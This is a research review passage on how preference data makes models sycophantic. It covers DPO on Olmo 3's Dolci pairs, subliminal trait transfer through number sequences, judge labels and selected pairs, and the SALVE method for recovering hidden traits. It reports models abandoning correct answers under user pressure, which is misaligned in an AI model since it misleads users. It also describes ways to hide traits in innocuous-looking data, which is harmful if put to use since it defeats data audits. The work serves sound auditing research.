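| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all of Dolci | 31.6% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO with the two Qwen models' roles reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on Dolci's chosen responses | 21.3% |

Training on the chosen responses alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Much of DPO's effect therefore comes from contrasting the chosen responses with the rejected ones. Six other methods that use such a contrast raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

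The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why. Suppose that model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Given two responses y and y′, one from each model, the odds that y is the chosen one are

p_C(y) × p_R(y′) / (p_C(y′) × p_R(y))

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each model would write a given text. The formula yields exactly these odds if the reward is

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

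The labels then reward anything that C is more likely to write than R. Blank and colleagues approximate the reward for giving way to the user as ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the two models' sycophancy rates. Qwen3 32B (C) abandons 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3 0.6B (R) abandons 0.6%, so the reward is about 3.1.

This argument covers only the kinds of text in the training data, and Dolci has almost no conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer. To test whether the reward extends to such conversations, the researchers trained 15 more students on new responses from nine models in the Qwen, Olmo and Llama families. The log-ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates (rank correlation 0.83).

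### Sycophancy or general ability

That correlation depends heavily on one small model. Qwen3 0.6B appears in six of the 16 teacher pairs, including those with the most extreme ratios. Without these six, the published rates give an R² of only about 0.2. One case also contradicts the rule. Qwen3 4B abandons slightly more correct answers than Qwen3 14B (6.7% against 5.3%), so choosing the 14B model's responses over the 4B model's should reduce sycophancy a little. Instead, the student's rate doubled to 24.5%, and it fell to 6.6% when the roles were reversed.

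The teacher's size could also explain the student's sycophancy, because the larger teacher is usually the more sycophantic one. In Olmo 2, however, the 7B model is more sycophantic than the 32B model, and choosing its responses produced the more sycophantic student (17.9% against 11.9%). This favours the teacher's sycophancy over its size as the explanation.

Some of what the students learned may be obedience to instructions rather than sycophancy. Several of the 11 messages order the model to correct itself, and the model can reply only with a letter, so it can obey only by picking another answer. Qwen3 0.6B almost never switches in response to these messages, but it switches 59% of the time when the user names a wrong answer, so it doesn't reliably keep its answer under pressure. It may be bad at acting on vague complaints. If so, training a student to prefer Qwen3 32B's responses would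 teach the student to act on them. Separating obedience from sycophancy would require pairs of teachers that are equally capable but differ in sycophancy.

Reversing the roles does not solve the problem. That student kept its correct answers, but its accuracy on the full set of exam questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because its wordy answers often hit the length limit before giving an answer letter.

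### Nothing suspicious in the pairs

An auditor who inspected Dolci for sycophancy would have predicted the wrong result. Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly both responses in each pair endorsed the user's position and whether that position was true. On average, the chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less than the rejected ones. In pairs where only one response agreed, the judge's ratings give these win rates:

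| User's position | Pairs where only one response agrees | Agreeing response wins |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Unverifiable | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

The labels show almost no sign of a problem, and this audit separates true claims from false ones, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend. But the audit lacks examples of the situation in the test. Only 4% of Dolci's pairs contain more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of them. In those 11, both responses comply with a reasonable request, and the chosen one is simply better.

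The researchers also tried to find and delete the pairs that caused the sycophancy. They used the attribution method from *Probe Based Data Attribution*, which ranks pairs by how closely their chosen-rejected difference in activations matches the change that DPO produced in the model. In that paper, deleting the top 30,000 pairs reduced a harmful behaviour by 63%. Here, deleting up to 60,000 pairs had little effect. A second method, designed to find pairs that carry a hidden trait, did not help either. Training a student on the 25,000 delta-learning pairs it ranked highest made the student at most 3 points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones.

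Training on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs suggests that many pairs each contribute a little to sycophancy. The sycophancy rate was 14.3% after 10,000 pairs, 17.9% after 20,000, 27.3% after 50,000 and 31.1% after 75,000, which is about the level of the released model. The researchers infer that a developer could delete over 70% of Dolci without reducing sycophancy. That holds only if the remaining pairs come from the delta-learning half, since the GPT-judged half has a weaker effect. Runs on more pairs also have more training steps, so the increase partly reflects longer training. Still, if 75,000 randomly chosen pairs are enough to produce this much sycophancy, deleting the worst 60,000 of 260,000 was unlikely to work.

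### Do the two studies disagree about Olmo 3?

Both studies tested the same released checkpoints of Olmo 3. DPO raised its SycEval score by only 3.3 points, yet it more than doubled the rate at which the model gave way in the test by Blank and colleagues. The user's wording explains most of the difference. SycEval's rebuttals always name a wrong answer, while the 11 objections name none. The second study also tried six objections that do name one:

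| Model | Gives way when no answer is named | Gives way when a wrong answer is named |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 after DPO on Dolci | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO on its own pairs | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO on Dolci | 28.6% | 60.8% |

After SFT, Olmo 3 already gave in almost every time the user supplied an answer, so DPO could add little to that behavior. DPO taught the model to also give in when the user expressed doubt without supplying an answer. The measurements are compatible, but each study missed something because it relied mainly on one kind of objection. Results on Goodfire's 15 sycophancy tests hardly changed after DPO on Dolci, and those tests might have missed the change in behavior for a similar reason.

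Preference training can greatly affect sycophancy, depending on who wrote the responses. In the Tülu 3 rows, which start from the same SFT checkpoint, training on Tülu 3's own pairs reduced sycophancy, while training on Dolci more than doubled it when the user named no answer. These results contradict the general conclusion of *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference training plays a comparatively minor part.

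The last column is also evidence against the idea that Dolci teaches models to give way in general, because Tülu 3 became firmer when the user named a wrong answer. The teachers' ratio fits this result. Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B give way to a named answer about equally often (54% and 59%), so the pairs should do little to teach this behavior. But reversing the two models' roles lowered Olmo 3's rate on named answers to 82%, which the ratio does not predict.

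### Which earlier data and which models to audit

Before blaming the preference pairs, an auditor should test the SFT checkpoint. If it is already sycophantic, the auditor also has to search the SFT data, starting with responses written by other chat models, and any data from a stage between pretraining and SFT. In SmolLM3, such a mid-training stage had already raised agreement with users' opinions to 96%, while the rate at which the model gave up correct answers rose from 25% to 53% in the SFT stage that followed. Scores along a sycophancy direction can suggest which datasets to leave out first in a trial run, but someone has to read the examples because a high score can be misleading, as it was for arithmetic about cows.

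For the preference data, the auditor should list the models that wrote the responses and test each of them, with objections that name an answer and objections that don't. With many models, Blank and colleagues weight each one's rate by the number of responses it contributed:

average rate = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Suppose a model that gives way 20% of the time wrote 70% of the chosen responses, and one that gives way 5% of the time wrote the rest. The chosen side then averages 15.5%. If the rejected side averages 5%, the contrast favours giving way by about three to one, however harmless the pairs look. The calculation requires a record of which model wrote each response, but no labels. Blank and colleagues had no such record for the original Tülu 3 pairs, so they could not do the calculation.

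The comparison matters most when one group of models writes most of the chosen responses and another writes most of the rejected ones. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all the candidates, so there are no differences between models to learn, and any preference for agreement must come from the votes. Drawing responses from many models reduces the problem but does not remove it. Curci and colleagues show that mixing models makes a trait uninformative only if the models that show it more often are not also the ones whose responses are usually chosen. Larger models tend to give better answers and also to give in to users more often, which may be why the GPT-judged half of Dolci still raised sycophancy.

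Blank and colleagues recommend generating the chosen and rejected responses with models that have similar sycophancy rates. This could conflict with delta learning, which *Olmo 3* says depends on a large difference in quality between the two responses. However, the model that writes the chosen responses need not be especially strong. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, training on pairs whose chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model produced benchmark results that matched those from Tülu 3's preference data, so developers have some freedom to look for a less sycophantic model.

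A short trial run can test the choice of response models. Olmo 3's sycophancy rate rose from 12.5% to 17.9% after training on 20,000 delta-learning pairs, less than a tenth of Dolci's size. That increase is far larger than the measurement error of under one point. A developer could have seen the problem at that stage and changed the response models before training on the rest.

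## Traits carried by pairs that look neutral

The Dolci pairs that made Olmo 3 give in to users contained almost no disputes between users and the model. In other experiments, the training data contained nothing a reader could connect to the trait the model learned. This is the hardest limit on auditing data by reading it, because a larger sample or a better judge doesn't help if no single pair shows the trait.

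### Numbers that pass on a liking for owls

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. They first reported this effect in 2025 and call it subliminal learning. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, students built on a different base model from the teacher's did not reliably pick up the preference, so the numbers seem to contain patterns specific to one model. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that only some traits transfer, and that which ones do depends on the model, the type of data and the training settings. GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference for sequoias through numbers but not through code.

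Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Most experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small matrices to a model and trains only those. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. A follow-up from July 2026, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, found that the trait also transfers when all the weights are trained, but only with a well-chosen learning rate and hundreds of thousands of number sequences. With preference pairs, in which the teacher's numbers were the chosen responses and the untouched model's numbers were the rejected ones, about 26,000 pairs had almost no effect, while about 250,000 passed on the trait with every size of LoRA matrix.

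### Small leanings that add up

Ordinary preference pairs can have the same effect as number sequences. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that training on some subsets of real preference datasets gives a model a trait that isn't visible in the pairs. One subset without any Spanish made a model answer in Spanish, and others gave models a new persona. The same subset worked on models with different architectures, which the number sequences did not.

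Their explanation is that almost every pair leans very slightly toward or away from many unrelated behaviours. An invented example shows how a reader could miss this. Suppose the pairs in a subset lean toward some trait by an average of 0.02 standard deviations. Someone who guessed the direction from a single pair would be right 50.8% of the time. Over 25,000 pairs, however, the total lean is 0.02 × √25,000, or about 3.2 standard deviations from zero, which is hard to mistake for chance.

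In an unfiltered dataset, pairs that lean in opposite directions should mostly cancel out. The trait appears because of which pairs are missing, so an auditor who has only the final subset lacks much of the evidence. Developers routinely filter preference data, often with a language model. If they kept the discarded pairs, an auditor could at least compare the two groups. Nobody has shown that ordinary quality filters create hidden traits in this way.

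MIT lecture notes interpret these effects as amplifying tendencies a model already has, not as giving it new information. This fits the earlier result that training can hardly amplify a trait the model never shows. But a chat model already has some tendency to flatter, so pairs that look neutral could still amplify it.

In the follow-up on LoRA, larger matrices weakened the transfer of traits from a small set of number sequences but strengthened the transfer from selected preference pairs. This difference appeared when the researchers asked for stories and everyday advice, but not when they asked for a favourite animal in one word. If the trend continues to full training, training all the weights may not prevent the transfer from selected pairs.

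### A judge that chooses between number sequences

An LLM judge can pass on a trait even when a neutral model writes every response. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B write five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy of the model, with a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal, determined which continuations were best and worst. The researchers then trained the first copy with DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs and asked it multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal.

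They also trained a model on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and a control model on pairs chosen by a judge without the animal prompt. The table shows the change in preference for the judge's animal:

| Judge's animal | Judge's labels, against control (points) | Reversed labels, against control (points) | Difference between the two (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
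| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The last column is the best evidence because the two models saw identical texts and differed only in which text counted as chosen. The judge had more influence than the one bit per pair that the paper attributes to the labels, because it also determined which two of the five sequences formed the pair. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five, which amounts to about 4.3 bits.

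Magistrali and colleagues also report that the signal grows when the trained model writes new sequences for a second round of judging. The difference did grow with SFT on the judge's favourite sequences, although the effects were small (for lions, it rose from 2.3 to 3.7 points). With DPO, it shrank for all three animals (for cats, it fell from 13.3 to 8.2 points).

The main limitation is that the researchers computed the judge's choices from the probabilities it assigned to each sequence, whereas a developer who buys labels normally asks a judge for a verdict. When they asked the judge which of two sequences it preferred, the effect reversed. The model trained on the judge's labels leaned more toward the target animal than the model trained on reversed labels in 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, where chance would give 50%. With a judge that had learned the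 preference in training and was also given the animal prompt, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%. The experiment shows that labels can carry a hidden trait, but not that the verdicts of an ordinary LLM judge usually do. The researchers also tested only one 7-billion-parameter model and three animals.

Labels can also spread a bias that the judge doesn't share. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering* that preference training amplifies a bias if the model being trained expresses it mainly in its better answers.

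### Do annotators' countries leave a trace?

Human annotators might pass on traits in a similar way. A Stanford student project, described in the LessWrong post *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, tested this with PRISM. The students selected roughly 600 pairs per country from annotators in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations that weren't about values or politics. They trained a separate copy of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on each country's pairs with DPO, then compared the copies' answers to international opinion surveys with those of people in each country.

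No copy matched its own country's opinions reliably better than those of the other countries. The copy trained on British choices even matched Chilean opinions slightly better than the one trained on Chilean choices. The American copy used slightly more colons, and the British one slightly more question marks. But a classifier using 22 measures of style correctly identified which of these two copies had written a text 52.7% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

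This null result is weak evidence that annotators' traits don't transfer. According to the post, the small model's existing biases could easily hide any effect of the training. Six hundred pairs is also very few, given that 26,000 pairs of number sequences had almost no effect in an experiment designed to produce one. Country may also be a poor choice of trait, because people from one country disagree about most of the survey questions. A better test would group annotators by something they strongly share and use tens of thousands of pairs.

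### Turning a dataset back into a prompt

If the evidence is spread over thousands of pairs, an auditor needs a method that uses all of them at once. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) proposes one called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization). SALVE keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a system prompt that makes the training data more likely, as fine-tuning does by changing the weights. The result is text that a person can read.

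The first step is to fit a soft prompt. A language model converts each token of an ordinary prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. In a soft prompt, those numbers can take any value and needn't correspond to words, so an optimiser can adjust them gradually. For number sequences, Hu and colleagues used 128 such lists and adjusted them to make the recorded responses as probable as possible. For preference pairs, they used 256 lists and minimised the DPO loss.

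Next, they put the soft prompt where the system prompt normally goes and asked the model to repeat its system prompt. Surprisingly, this often produces a readable description of what the soft prompt does. It also often produces a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE doesn't rely on a single answer.

The last step is a search over wordings, one sentence at a time:

1. The model proposes 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best partial prompts so far, which gives 64 candidates.
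2. Each candidate replaces the soft prompt as an ordinary text prompt, and the researchers measure how well the model then fits 256 of the training examples.
3. The four candidates with the best fit go on to the next round.

SALVE runs for 12 rounds, or eight for preference pairs, and returns the prompt with the best fit from any round. The second step keeps a sentence only if it helps explain the data, which guards against fluent but baseless descriptions.

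### Why the data can identify the prompt

Suppose that a model wrote all the responses under a hidden system prompt s\*. For any other prompt s, the average loss on those responses is

loss(s) = H(s\*) + KL(responses under s\* ‖ responses under s)

H(s\*) measures how random the original responses were and does not depend on s. The second term is the KL divergence between the two distributions of responses, which is never negative and is zero when s produces the same distribution as s\*. The hidden prompt therefore has the lowest possible loss. Hu and colleagues also prove that, except in cases with probability zero, no other prompt reaches this minimum.

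The proof assumes that a single prompt produced the data and that the auditor searches with the model that wrote the responses. It also assumes unlimited data, with responses sampled from the model's full distribution and none filtered out. The experiments used 10,000 responses and discarded badly formatted ones, so the proof gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that a prompt with nearly the lowest loss resembles the true one. On the number data, the average loss was 0.523 with no prompt and 0.410 with the true prompt. SALVE's prompts reached 0.437, which closes 76% of the gap, but another method closed 63% of it with gibberish. Asking the model to write the prompt restricts the search to readable text.

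The theory is even weaker for preference pairs. Hu and colleagues prove that the hidden prompt has the lowest loss if each label also records how strongly that prompt favours the chosen response, but most real datasets record only which response was chosen. They also don't prove that the hidden prompt is the only one with the lowest loss.

### Eighteen of twenty hidden prompts

Hu and colleagues first tested SALVE on number sequences that Qwen 2.5 7B had written under prompts to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. They ran it five times for each animal, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts included the right animal. One included the phrase "a profound love for cats". The model named the animal as its favourite 88% of the time when given the recovered prompts as system prompts, compared with 98% under the original prompts.

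An older method, LARGO, also has the model put a soft prompt into words. It succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, so the sentence-by-sentence search added little here. None of the seven methods that don't put a soft prompt into words named an animal. In one of them, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data, proposed prompts and saw how well each fitted. Its best attempt on the cat data described a "strict numeric puzzle solver". That describes the visible task reasonably well but leaves out cats, which an LLM judge reading such data would also miss.

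SALVE also recovered the animal from the data of two Llama students that barely changed under the usual training. These models did pick up the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt, or trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers. Detecting a trait therefore means that it is in the data, but whether a model learns it depends partly on the training method. If a model doesn't pick up a trait in a trial run, that doesn't prove the dataset is safe with another method.

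### Sycophancy hidden in Tulu 2.5

The test closest to a real audit used Tulu 2.5, an earlier preference collection from Ai2. Hu and colleagues used Aden-Ali and colleagues' method with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model to select 25,000 pairs associated with sycophancy and another 25,000 associated with an evil persona from about 740,000 candidates. They then trained that model and four others on each subset and found that the intended trait was stronger than after training on random pairs.

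They ran SALVE three times with each of the five models. To score a recovered prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 read it and made five guesses about how training would change the model, and a second call checked whether any guess matched the hidden trait. The score is the share of ten attempts that succeeded:

| Method | Sycophancy pairs | Evil-persona pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SALVE | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| SALVE without the sentence-by-sentence search | 0.46 | 0.44 |
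| LARGO, best of three settings | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On random pairs from the same collection, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts with scores near zero. This is good evidence that it detects something specific to the selected pairs, even when the search uses a different model from the one that guided the selection. SALVE's search clearly helped with the evil persona, but for sycophancy LARGO scored at least as well as SALVE, and the margins of error are wide.

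Individual runs were much less reliable than the averages suggest. On the sycophancy pairs, nine of the 15 prompts scored 0.8 or more, but five scored 0.1 or less. One failed prompt told the model to be mean, and another asked for sarcasm and pictures of cats. Each of the five models produced at least one high-scoring prompt in its three runs, so an auditor should run the method several times, but would then have to decide which prompt to trust.

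### Biases that never had a prompt

Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to carry a trait, and most of those traits began as a written prompt, which annotators' biases do not. The nearest evidence comes from number sequences generated by a teacher model that was given its animal preference by adding a trait direction to its activations. SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, the search's candidates included a prompt naming the animal, but another prompt fitted the data better. Natural biases may be similarly hard to express in a few sentences.

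Dolci's delta-learning pairs would be a useful next test. Nobody planted the sycophancy that models learn from them, and deleting suspicious pairs failed to remove it. Hu and colleagues mention such cases as a next step.

Real datasets also contain many preferences, while SALVE returns a single prompt. When the researchers diluted the animal data with unrelated numbers, SALVE could still name the animal at about the same dilution levels where the student still learned the preference. That is encouraging, but the added numbers carried no trait of their own. In Dolci, the strongest preferences concern formatting and compliance, so a single prompt might describe those and omit a weaker preference for flattery. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing the data into groups and finding a prompt for each. Feature-based discovery could supply the groups, although a trait spread evenly over all the pairs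 might be too weak to detect in any one group.

### False alarms and cost

With only 15 runs, the random pairs give just a rough estimate of how often SALVE would raise a false alarm. The highest score, 0.4 for sycophancy, came from a run that returned an empty prompt. With nothing to read, Claude guessed sycophancy in four of ten attempts, presumably because it is a common fault in chat models. An auditor who receives that guess should therefore check how often it comes up for random pairs. The scoring was also easier than a real audit, because the second call was given the trait to look for.

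The model that writes the prompt can also distort it. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy pairs included a promise to give only compliments, followed by the phrase "very judgmental about carbs". In a separate test on harmful instructions hidden in a cipher, Gemma 4 31B often produced prompts about refusing harmful requests. Hu and colleagues suspect that its safety training affected the wording. Such a prompt could easily reassure an auditor when the data would train a model to do the opposite.

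The best way to check a suspicious prompt is to do a trial training run and compare it with a run on random pairs from the same source. The comparison is needed because fine-tuning on almost anything can shift a model's answers to open questions, such as what its favourite tree is. The auditor should measure the probability of the suspected answer as well as how often it appears. In one run from the follow-up on LoRA, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start of training, but the word didn't appear in sampled answers for about a thousand steps.

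One run of SALVE on the number data took about 1.5 hours on a single A100 GPU. Hu and colleagues give no time for preference pairs, which need a longer soft prompt and two responses per example, and Dolci is ten times the size of the Tulu subsets. Still, any developer who can train on such a dataset should be able to afford a few runs on a small model. The trial training and testing needed to follow up each suspicious prompt would probably cost more.
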